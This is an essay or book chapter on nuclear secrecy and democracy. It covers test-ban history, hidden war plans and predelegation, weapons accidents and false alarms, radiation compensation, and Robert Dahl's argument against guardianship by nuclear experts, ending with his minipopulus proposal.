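The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Los Alamos National Laboratory and the National Security Archive trace the treaty partly to the outcry over the Bravo test.

Public pressure made governments consider a test ban. In April 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected even a temporary halt, because the United States might lose its lead. By 1957 Gallup found 63% of Americans in favour of stopping if every other country did, and from late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing for almost three years. But voters had not forced the change at an election. Adlai Stevenson proposed banning hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign, and lost heavily.

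Diplomacy explains the timing better. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy wanted to stop more countries, above all China, from getting the bomb, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Kennedy did not feel that the public was pushing him into the treaty. Early letters to the White House ran about fifteen to one against it, and he helped organise a campaign to win people over.

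The form of the treaty fits both explanations. It banned the tests that caused most of the fallout, which were also the easiest to detect from abroad. The two sides had failed to agree on the inspections that a ban on underground tests seemed to need. The United States went on to conduct several hundred more tests underground, and there was much less protest, which suggests that fear of fallout had mattered a great deal. The 1963 treaty probably depended on that public fear, but it also took the missile crisis to get the leaders to sign.

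### French Polynesia

France did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. From 1966 to 1974 it tested bombs in the air over two atolls in French Polynesia, and it continued testing underground until 1996. Polynesians were French citizens and could vote, unlike the Marshall Islanders, but they were a tiny share of the electorate and lived about 10,000 miles from Paris. Van Buuren writes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that secrecy about the tests helped make possible the "radiological poisoning" of thousands of civilians.

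The worst known case is a test on 17 July 1974, whose cloud drifted over Tahiti, the territory's most populated island. Officials tracked the cloud but warned no one. In 2021 researchers and journalists reconstructed the doses from declassified military documents. They estimated that about 110,000 people, most of the territory's population, could have received enough radiation to qualify for compensation under French law. As in St Louis, outsiders investigated the exposure, but they had to wait almost forty years for the documents.

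### Compensation since 2025

The United States began paying some of its radiation victims in 1990, under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. The law covered uranium miners and "downwinders", people who had lived in certain areas downwind of the Nevada tests and later developed particular diseases. It lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived and expanded it in a tax and spending law of 4 July 2025 (Kimball 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*).

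Downwinders used to get $50,000 in compensation. Eligible claimants now get a single payment of $100,000 and have until 31 December 2027 to apply, according to TCHealth's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program*. The compensation law also now covers people exposed to fallout from the 1945 Trinity test, who were previously excluded, as Axios reported in *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025). Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) explains that they must have one of the listed diseases and have lived in New Mexico for at least a year between 1944 and 1962. Some exposed communities are still left out, and a bill described by the Office of Congressman Moylan (2026) would extend the law to more of them.

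The Marshall Islanders have separate compensation arrangements. The United States paid the islanders harmed by the Bravo test nothing until the mid-1960s, and set up a trust fund only in the 1980s. A tribunal later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, but the fund started with only $150 million, and most of the awards remain unpaid.

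## War plans, advance permission to fire and concealed accidents, 1953 to 1983

Outsiders exposed fallout by collecting and analysing physical evidence such as ash and teeth. War plans and orders about who could start a nuclear war left no such evidence, so the public learned about them from occasional leaks and, decades later, from declassified documents. Presidents and their advisers were not always fully informed either.

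### Permission to fire without the president

Most Americans in the 1950s believed that only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule now called sole authority. Under that rule, if a surprise attack killed the president or cut off Washington, there might be nobody left with the right to strike back. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953 and had a heart attack and a stroke in office, addressed this risk by giving military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, a practice called predelegation.

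Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons in 1956 and approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the commanders of American forces in the Atlantic and Europe, and for the head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gives this chronology.

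*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower tightened the drafts so that nobody could accidentally assume the authority to use nuclear weapons. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and they had to certify that they had not shown them to anyone else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might restrict the weapons or even expel American forces. The secrecy was therefore partly meant to keep the instructions from allied countries where the weapons might be used.

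McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the orders for Johnson in September 1964. According to Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, they covered four situations:

| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | Permitted target |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from the air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
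| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort consistent with preserving the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

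The case in the last row carried the most risk of starting a nuclear war. Burr points out that the instructions did not distinguish clearly between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany and the president had been out of reach, the general in charge could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

Bundy had warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy kept the orders, and they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in January 1963 that predelegation was not in the country's interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, but fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson renew it.

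Eisenhower had also wanted to stop commanders from passing the authority down to their subordinates without presidential approval. Ellsberg (2009), in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, reports that Admiral Harry Felt had done so in the Pacific, for use if communications failed. Links between Washington and Hawaii, and between Hawaii and the western Pacific, each failed about once a day. If Ellsberg is right, Eisenhower did not control who else received the authority he had secretly delegated. The claim rests on Ellsberg's own account, but he was in the Pacific in 1959 and 1960 to study the command system, and he told Bundy about the delegation in 1961.

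### What voters heard in 1964

Predelegation became an election issue in 1964, when the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, proposed giving senior commanders some authority over nuclear weapons. President Johnson replied in Seattle on 16 September that the release of nuclear weapons would come "by Presidential decision alone" (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks in Seattle on the Control of Nuclear Weapons*). He had approved the updated predelegation orders less than six months earlier.

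Bundy advised Johnson on 22 September that this position was inaccurate and open to "the charge of deception". He preferred a statement that instructions already existed for some very specialised contingencies. That would have revealed no target or procedure, but Johnson never corrected the record.

The secret partly leaked. Time's *The Fear & the Facts* reported during the campaign that Johnson already delegated such authority, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had. It added that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had received written notice in 1957 of plans to delegate some of it to NATO's commander in Europe. So predelegation was at most a shallow secret for that article's readers. But they had to decide whether to believe a magazine or the president, and only the president could produce the orders. Many people must have voted on whether to adopt a policy that was already in force.

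Johnson eventually found a serious fault in the orders. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that until October 1968 they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing this, and Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told Johnson, "This was dangerous."

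Bundy's summary four years earlier had mentioned retaliation against the Soviet Union but not China. Johnson had approved the full instructions, so he may have known, but a president relying on the summary would not have learned that China might be destroyed for something it had not done.

Historians published references to predelegation in the early 1980s, but the government began releasing documents only in 1998, after appeals by the National Security Archive. It released the record of the 1968 meeting in 2012, nine years after the original request. Parts of the instructions remain secret.

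### The first integrated war plan

By 1960 the Army, Navy and Air Force had separate nuclear war plans, which often targeted the same places. The Single Integrated Operational Plan combined them. Its first version, SIOP-62, was named for fiscal year 1962 and took effect in 1961.

If the United States struck first on warning of a Soviet attack, the U.S. war plan SIOP-62 would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The high-alert forces alone would have sent 1,706 weapons to 725 targets. These numbers come from the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004). The planners wanted to be nearly certain of destroying each target, so a city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton bombs. The bomb that devastated Nagasaki in 1945 yielded about 22 kilotons.

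In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg, then a consultant to the Defense Department, drafted a question for the White House to send to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asking how many people their war plans would kill in the Soviet Union and China. His friends in the Air Force believed nobody had ever worked this out, and he hoped to embarrass the Chiefs. But they answered promptly with a graph that started at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million after six months.

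He then asked about the rest of the world. By his account, the Chiefs predicted roughly 100 million more deaths in Eastern Europe, possibly 100 million in Western Europe depending on the wind, and another 100 million in mostly neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and India. This brought the total to about 600 million people, a fifth of humanity, not counting deaths from any Soviet retaliation.

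A document from the time supports the general scale but gives lower figures. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the Joint Chiefs estimated in June 1961 that the full force would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Ellsberg's later figure includes deaths over six months, which may explain part of the gap. The figures for Eastern Europe are harder to reconcile, because the Chiefs expected about 2.6 million casualties in Poland, less than a tenth of its population, whereas 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe would have meant killing nearly everyone in the region. The figure of 212 million for the two main targets is therefore better supported than the 600 million.

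Either number may be too low. Ellsberg cites the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden's finding that the planners left out deaths from fire because fire was harder to predict than blast. Nobody had yet considered whether smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Scientists published that idea, nuclear winter, in the early 1980s, and they still argue about how severe it would be. A physicist had thought of the atmospheric ignition problem before the first nuclear test, but the superpowers had already built their arsenals and planned their attacks before anyone asked about nuclear winter.

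Voters knew that nuclear war would be terrible, but not what their own government had chosen to do in one. In the same Seattle speech, Johnson said that a full exchange would kill almost 300 million people. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that SIOP-62 did not distinguish between communist countries that were fighting the United States and those that were not. Any citizen who had seen the target list could have raised the same objection, because it took no technical knowledge.

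### What presidents and their advisers were shown

Eisenhower reportedly said that the nuclear war plan SIOP-62 frightened the devil out of him, but he still approved it. Kennedy had seen casualty estimates, but he did not get a detailed formal briefing on the plan until 13 September 1961, nearly eight months into his presidency and during the Berlin crisis. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961) preserves that briefing.

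McNamara wanted alternatives to destroying everything at once. The next plan, SIOP-63, had five main options, two of which avoided cities. But *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) finds that the plan still required very high levels of damage and assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. Its basic design lasted until the mid-1970s. So even when civilian leaders saw the problem and gave instructions, they could still get much of the old plan back.

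Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had their first SIOP briefing a week after Nixon took office in January 1969, and the choices startled them. When Kissinger visited the Strategic Air Command in March 1970, its commander cabled Washington that certain aspects of the plan "were deliberately not gone into" (National Security Archive, 2005). The cable is unusually direct evidence because the commander himself recorded withholding information from the president's closest adviser on the subject.

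A president would order an attack using the "Football", a briefcase that a military aide carries nearby. It contains the attack options and the means of contacting the military. The president carries a separate card of codes to prove who is giving the order. Bill Gulley, a former director of the White House Military Office, wrote in his 1980 memoir *Breaking Cover* that no president in his time had received more than one briefing on the contents of the case, given among dozens of others before he took office. The contents changed constantly, but Gulley knew of no president who had been given an update.

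Gulley's account is one official's recollection, and it covers the briefcase, not everything presidents knew about nuclear war. Nixon took part in an exercise aboard an airborne command post in May 1969 and asked many questions, especially about how many people would die. But if Gulley was right, presidents had barely practised a decision that only they were supposed to make. In 1994 Russian president Boris Yeltsin suggested to Bill Clinton that they both get rid of their briefcases. Clinton replied that the Football was an important symbol of civilian control, according to National Security Archive (2018).

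### Several warheads on each missile

In the 1960s American engineers developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send warheads to several targets. It was a cheap way to add warheads and overwhelm any Soviet missile defences, but it would cause problems once the Soviet Union copied it.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would have to use all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500 silos. With three warheads per missile, the attacker could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Both sides would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, and to fire quickly if they thought the other side was about to.

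McNamara revealed the MIRV programme in 1967, after years of secret development. Scientists outside the government and several senators then argued for stopping it, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both superpowers to suspend deployment. The resolution was not binding, and the first American MIRVs went into service that June. The Soviet Union deployed its own within about five years, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully.

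Dahl later used MIRV as an example of expert failure. The example is fair, though secrecy was only part of the cause. Critics argued against MIRV in public before it was deployed, but because of the earlier secrecy, they began when the weapon was nearly ready and stopping it would have meant giving up an American lead.

### Chevaline

Britain's submarines carried American Polaris missiles with British warheads. In the early 1970s British officials feared that Soviet defences around Moscow might stop the missiles, so the government began a secret upgrade called Chevaline. It replaced one of each missile's three warheads with decoys and equipment for releasing them.

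Edward Heath's Conservative government started the Chevaline project, and Labour continued it after winning power in 1974. A handful of ministers oversaw it, and the full Cabinet heard about it only in general terms. In its manifesto for the October 1974 election, Labour said it had renounced any intention of moving to a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Ministers could say that Chevaline only improved the existing generation, but voters could not judge that claim.

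Parliament found out on 24 January 1980, when the Conservative defence secretary, Francis Pym, announced the project and its cost of about £1 billion, up from an early estimate of £175 million. Inflation explains much, but not all, of the increase. In 1982 the House of Commons committee that examines public spending complained that nobody had told Parliament about the project's costs as they rose.

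There was good reason to hide the design of the decoys from the Soviet Union, but secrecy about their cost protected two governments from questions by their own MPs. Almost thirty years after Churchill discovered Labour's hidden atomic spending, a government of either party could still hide ten times as much.

### Goldsboro

Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. Three of the eight crew members died. The Air Force said at the time that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*.

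Parker Jones reached a different conclusion in 1969. He supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, the government laboratory responsible for the bombs' non-nuclear parts. In a secret memo quoted by Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013), he wrote that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. One bomb's parachute had opened, and the bomb had gone through much of its arming sequence. Jones thought a short circuit during the plane's break-up could plausibly have bypassed the last switch. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that he also concluded this type of bomb was not safe enough for bombers kept constantly in the air.

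The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, and the *Guardian* published it in 2013. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *The Final Switch* (2013) explains that Jones wrote it to assess a popular account of the accident, published in 1962 by Ralph Lapp, the physicist who had earlier estimated Bravo's fallout. Jones found major errors in the account, which got several details wrong, including the size of the bomb. But Jones, the government's own expert, privately confirmed Lapp's claim that a single switch had prevented an explosion.

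According to a Sandia report released later, both bombs were set to "safe", but the crash itself set off mechanical actions inside them (National Security Archive, 2014). One can say that the safety system worked, because the last switch held, or that it depended on a single part. McNamara took the second view. At the January 1963 meeting where he criticised predelegation, he told officials that only the failure of two wires to cross had averted a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. The people living under the flight paths had heard only the Air Force's assurance.

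### False alarms at NORAD

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Someone had let test data into the live warning system. Radars and satellites showed no missiles, and the alarm ended.

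More false warnings came on 3 and 6 June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of incoming missiles would go. A faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines during the second alarm.

In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, got a 3 a.m. call reporting a Soviet attack and was about to wake Carter when a second call cancelled the warning. One account from the National Security Archive dates this to November 1979. The June 1980 alarm fits better, because it came in the early hours, while the November one came during the working morning in Washington.

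These alarms were much less secret than Goldsboro. The press reported the first within a day, and the Pentagon admitted that a test had caused it. In October 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a report of 147 false indications in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was possible. Officials were more worried in private than they sounded in public. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that more false warnings were possible. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such alarms were not rare and that complacency about them was disturbing.

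Time reported that Brown also assured Carter there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data. Each time, the officers on duty checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. But these alarms came when US-Soviet relations were poor, not during a military confrontation. They are therefore weaker evidence of what officers would have done in October 1962, when an attack would have seemed much more likely.

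### The case for keeping it secret

Some of this secrecy was necessary. If Soviet commanders had known the routes of American bombers or the timing of the attack, they could have prepared for it, and the threat of retaliation would have become less credible. This justifies hiding operational details, but not the estimated number of deaths in neutral countries, because that estimate would not have helped Soviet air defences.

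Deterrence was actually a reason to make predelegation public. An enemy would be less tempted to kill the president if it knew that others could still strike back. Soviet leaders may have guessed that commanders had this authority, and there was a good reason to hide which ones held it. But Eisenhower could have announced the principle without naming them, and Dulles's worry about the allies helps explain why he did not.

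Defenders can also say that the system worked, since no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon later listed 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. That record makes a very high risk per accident unlikely, but 32 accidents are too few to show that the risk was low enough to accept. Even if each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance that none of them caused one. The number of real trials was also smaller than 32, because several of the bombs lacked a part they needed for a nuclear explosion.

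The defenders' best argument is that insiders found many of the faults and fixed some of them. Johnson's advisers corrected the 1968 orders. Engineers at Sandia designed electrical barriers that open only for a unique signal, and components that fail early in a fire and leave the bomb unable to explode. But the armed services were slow to pay for these improvements and kept some older weapons without them into the late 1980s.

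Coded locks, known as permissive action links, are the clearest success. They stop a weapon from working until someone enters the right combination. In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, in some places guarded by a single American sentry. They pressed the new administration to act, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Many officers had disliked the idea because a lock might fail in wartime. This check worked without public disclosure because the committee's members had security clearances, but it did take elected people from outside the armed forces to insist on the locks. The Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles for the rest of the Cold War.

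## Dahl's case against rule by nuclear experts, 1953 to 1989

Unlike the members of Congress who insisted on locks for the weapons in Europe, Robert Dahl questioned the wider arrangement, in which a few people with security clearances ran the arsenal on everyone else's behalf. He had co-written a pamphlet, *Domestic control of atomic energy* (Dahl and Brown, 1951). Two years later he edited a collection of essays on the political effects of atomic energy and contributed a gloomy one of his own, *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (Dahl, 1953).

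Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) reprints the main passages of Dahl's argument. Dahl thought it barely debatable that democracy was not working for atomic energy policy. He argued that secrecy let a few people control decisions that probably mattered to more people than any old-fashioned dictator's had. But he did not think ending it would be enough, because the choices themselves seemed too difficult for most people to understand and control. He allowed that the problem might be temporary, while a healthy democracy adjusted to something new. If it was not, he thought atomic energy was one of a growing number of subjects for which democratic theory had "no rational answer".

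Dahl offered an answer three decades later, in lectures published as *Controlling nuclear weapons* (1985). He gave a shortened version in Santiago in March 1985, while Chile was under General Augusto Pinochet's military rule. In 1953 he had worried about whether ordinary people could understand atomic policy, and by 1985 he was also asking whether anyone else was qualified to decide it for them. Dahl (1989) then devoted two chapters of *Democracy and its critics* to guardianship, which he treated, like anarchism, as a fundamental opponent of democracy.

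### The guardians' case at its strongest

In *Justificacion de la democracia* (Dahl, 1988), an essay adapted from the work that became the 1989 book, Dahl begins from the principle that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. He admits that this principle does not lead to democracy by itself. If a small group understood everyone's good better than the rest, and could secure it better, equal consideration would favour letting that group rule as guardians.

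Nuclear weapons make rule by expert guardians more tempting. Voters who make a mistake about farm subsidies can correct it at the next election, but they might not get the chance after a nuclear war. The guardians would only have to be good enough by human standards, and if today's scientists and generals lack moral training, a state could presumably provide it. A supporter could add that the guardians would have a strong reason to be careful, because they and their families would die in the same war as everyone else.

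### Five moral questions

Dahl's first reply is that nobody can settle nuclear policy with technical knowledge alone. He relied on *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter that the Catholic bishops of the United States published in 1983. The letter had fierce critics, but according to Dahl even they did not deny that decisions about nuclear weapons require moral judgement. He took five questions from it and from the argument it provoked:

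1. Could a nuclear war ever be justified? The bishops could imagine no situation that would justify starting one, however limited. President Eisenhower had written privately in 1956 that war would soon mean destroying the enemy and committing suicide. But even if starting such a war is always wrong, it remains unclear how large a risk of one a government may run.
2. Is deterrence permissible? Each side tries to prevent a war by convincing the other that, if attacked, it would fight one that nobody could justify. Some opponents thought that no risk of nuclear war was acceptable and wanted the United States to disarm unilaterally. Supporters of deterrence answered that disarming might itself bring on a war, or end in Soviet domination.
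3. When, if ever, should a country use the weapons? In the Catholic doctrine of just war, force must have some chance of success, do harm in proportion to the good it achieves, and never directly target civilians. The bishops concluded that it would be wrong to strike Soviet cities even after the Soviets had destroyed American ones.
4. Which targets are permissible? It sounds better to aim at military bases than at cities, but the difference can be small in practice. In a 1962 war game run by the West German defence ministry, 10 to 15 million people notionally died although the planners had chosen only military targets. The Pentagon's own list had 60 military targets in Moscow.
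5. When would it be right to give in? Almost nobody had studied how to end a nuclear war once it had begun. A social scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, had tried to discuss ending wars and found that the subject was taboo.

Each of these questions mixes facts with values. Someone who believes that any use of nuclear weapons would probably lead to all-out war, and that all-out war is always wrong, has to oppose using them first. A general might know enough to correct the belief about escalation, but has no special authority on whether all-out war is wrong.

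Dahl saw no reason to think that the officials who made nuclear policy were unusually good at moral judgement. He suspected that their training might even dull it, and that they might avoid the moral questions because they found them so disturbing. He quoted Paul Bracken, who had written a book on the command of nuclear forces. Bracken thought that much of what passed for strategic debate was a façade of logic that let people get on with the daily work of deterrence.

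Some experts, however, thought harder about the moral questions than most politicians did. They included the Chicago scientists who wanted the United States to demonstrate the atomic bomb before using it on a city, and the advisers who warned in 1949 that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide. But other experts with the same facts disagreed with them. Dahl's argument works even if many experts are morally serious, as long as their expertise doesn't settle these disagreements.

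Dahl did not object to leaving technical matters to specialists. In *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (Schaefer, 1986), a review of his book, Carmen Schaefer explained that, in his view, people may have to let the better informed make some decisions for them. But if they also assume that the better informed are better at moral choices, they become "political children" with officials as their parents.

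### What specialists do not know

A supporter of guardianship can reply that today's officials are the wrong guardians, and that the state should train better ones who combine moral judgement with technical knowledge. Dahl thought this was impossible, for three reasons.

Modern knowledge is so extensive that people can become expert only by specialising, which leaves them ignorant of most other things. A physicist who understands warheads may know little about Soviet politics. No single science combines the moral and technical knowledge needed to govern, either. Dahl suggested that philosophers or social scientists who think theirs does should test this by setting out their policies in a dozen fields and letting specialists in each examine them.

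Finally, technical advice often depends on untested assumptions about how the world works. Ordinary people tend to believe in Murphy's law, that if something can go wrong, it probably will. Dahl thought experience supported this belief as well as it supports many generalisations in the social sciences, though it is not a scientific law. Critics of MIRV had used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would copy it. In 1982 NORAD, the command that watched for a Soviet attack, still had no reliable emergency power supply for its warning centre, a problem everyone had somehow overlooked.

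Dahl also cited a review of forecasting research that found experts in many fields predicted little or no better than laypeople. John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential inquiry into the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, had met distinguished scientists whose beliefs about nuclear power bordered on fanaticism.

This evidence has limits. Bethe was right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and a survey of laypeople would not have helped him work that out. But nuclear strategy depends on predicting what a rival government will do and whether a large organisation will fail to install a generator, and experts do much worse at both.

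### Where expertise runs out

Even perfect forecasts would not settle most policy choices, because nearly all of them involve risk. Dahl illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine that an unusual flu was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 on average, but most people chose the first.

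The psychologists then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time most people chose the second, although only the wording had changed. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

Everyone at least knows the odds in the flu problem. Dahl's main example is closer to real policy. A government can choose between two strategies for dealing with a nuclear-armed enemy. The first has a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, virtually every American will die. The second has a much lower chance of avoiding war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population.

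He gave no probabilities, so some invented ones help to show the difficulty. The United States had about 240 million people in 1985. The first strategy would therefore kill 240 million people if it failed, and the second 60 million. To get the average, or expected, number of deaths, one multiplies these figures by the chance of war:

| Chance of war, first strategy | Chance of war, second strategy | Expected deaths, first strategy | Expected deaths, second strategy |
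|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 12 million | 24 million |
| 10% | 40% | 24 million | 24 million |
| 20% | 40% | 48 million | 24 million |

The second strategy has fewer expected deaths if war is less than four times as likely under it as under the first. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the first strategy carries a 5% or a 20% chance of war. Nobody could measure that chance because there had never been a war between two nuclear powers, and experts could only guess within a wide range.

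Suppose an expert somehow knew that the middle row was right. Both strategies have 24 million expected deaths, but the first gives the country a 90% chance of peace and a 10% chance of ceasing to exist. The second gives it only a 60% chance of peace, but the country will survive in some form. A person who most wants to avoid the worst outcome will choose the second, and a person who most wants to avoid any nuclear war will choose the first. People may also disagree about whether losing a whole nation is more than four times as bad as losing a quarter of it. Dahl concluded that there could be no "expert" answer to choices like these.

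The example leaves out everyone outside the United States. A war that most Americans survive might still kill tens of millions of Russians, Germans and Finns, who would probably prefer the strategy that makes war less likely.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Even if people with all the necessary knowledge existed, supporters of guardianship would still have to show that it was safe to give them power. Dahl later stressed that these are separate claims, and that someone qualified to be your agent may not be qualified to be your ruler.

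Dahl relied here on two Victorian writers. Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. John Stuart Mill argued that people are safe from harm by others only to the extent that they can and do protect themselves. In 1861, when working men in Britain could not vote for Parliament, Mill asked whether its members ever looked at a question through a working man's eyes, though he did not accuse them of meaning harm. The same could be said of the commanders who in 1954 left the people of Ailuk, who also had no vote, in the fallout.

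Mill's point helps explain why Dahl cared so much about whether people could take back their authority. He accepted that officials in a democracy sometimes abuse the authority voters delegate to them. But the Americans who managed nuclear weapons were at least partly under political control, had grown up with democratic values and might care about public opinion. True guardians would have none of these restraints and would probably regard public opinion as ignorance.

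It is also unclear how guardianship would begin. Somebody would have to choose the first guardians and decide how to replace them. Dahl warned that if the guardians chose their own successors, they might turn into a hereditary club. If somebody else chose the successors, that person or group would need the judgement that only guardians are supposed to have.

Dahl thought history supported him. The Republic of Venice may have been a fairly successful guardianship, but the conditions that made it possible no longer existed. Twentieth-century authoritarian regimes had often claimed to be the only true guardians of the common good. They had confirmed Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt, and had made enormous blunders, partly because subordinates distorted the information they passed up to their rulers. None had found a satisfactory way to choose and train guardians or remove bad ones.

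This is good evidence against handing a whole state to guardians, but weaker evidence against a powerful nuclear agency inside a democracy. Elected governments have also done badly with nuclear weapons. An elected government bombed Hiroshima, and despite a free press, the Strategic Air Command withheld parts of the war plan from Henry Kissinger.

Dahl also argued that democracy is better than guardianship whether the two are compared at their worst or at their best. A cautious person should choose the system whose failures are least terrible, and an imperfect democracy is much better to live under than an imperfect dictatorship. Democracy is also better at its best, because under ideal guardians only the guardians would be free to help make the laws. The argument from failures is less convincing for nuclear weapons. The worst outcome, a nuclear war, is the same under either system, so what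 matters is which system is more likely to blunder into one.

Dahl's last argument was that a public that never makes hard choices never learns how to make them, just as an adult whose parents still decided everything would not mature. He admitted in *Justificacion de la democracia* that this depends on an empirical claim about how governments affect their citizens, and that social scientists had made little progress in testing it. Nobody could learn much from a mistake that started a nuclear war, but people can learn from smaller decisions. The St Louis tooth survey taught thousands of families about fallout, and the arguments over nuclear testing gave the public practice in judging a risk that officials had wanted to judge alone.

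### The minipopulus and other remedies

Dahl did not think citizens already knew enough to make these decisions, but he thought improving the leaders would do nothing for the citizens. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (Dahl, 1987), which draws on the 1985 book, he wanted people to know enough to judge either the issue itself or whom they could trust with it, and on what terms.

Dahl hoped that new communications technology would help. A citizen could use an interactive television channel to ask for a list of the main political issues. She could choose a ranking by a random sample of 1,600 citizens, a list of what people like her considered important, or one drawn up by a commission of scholars. She could then read, watch or listen to an explanation of any issue at a level of difficulty that suited her. If enough people complained that something was missing, the scholars would have to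 deal with it.

The scholars would also set out the possible policies, estimate the consequences of each and say how reliable the estimates were. Professional associations and learned academies would appoint the scholars, to keep the government from controlling them.

Dahl's most original proposal was the minipopulus, which he first suggested in 1970. About a thousand citizens, chosen at random, would spend a year studying a single issue, meeting by telecommunications with help from scholars and staff. One assembly might choose the issues, and each of the others would study one. At the end of the year the members would rank the possible policies. They could not make laws, but officials who disagreed with them would have to explain why.

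Members of the minipopulus are chosen at random because a large random sample usually has about the same mix of opinions as the population it is drawn from. If 60% of an informed public would favour a policy, between 57% and 63% of a random thousand usually will too. The minipopulus should therefore show roughly what the whole country would think if everyone had a year to study the question. This assumes that most of the people invited agree to take part, and that a few persuasive members, or the scholars advising them, do not sway the whole assembly.

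Dahl saw that relying on scholars might bring back Plato's guardians in democratic form, and wrote, "I confess I worry about that danger". He was right to worry, because he suggested that academies might choose commission members the way they choose their own, by a vote of existing members, and in 1998 he listed the same practice among the problems with guardianship. Unlike Plato's guardians, his scholars could not force anyone to do anything. But they could still shape the outcome by leaving a policy off the list, so he wanted citizens to be able to challenge what they left out.

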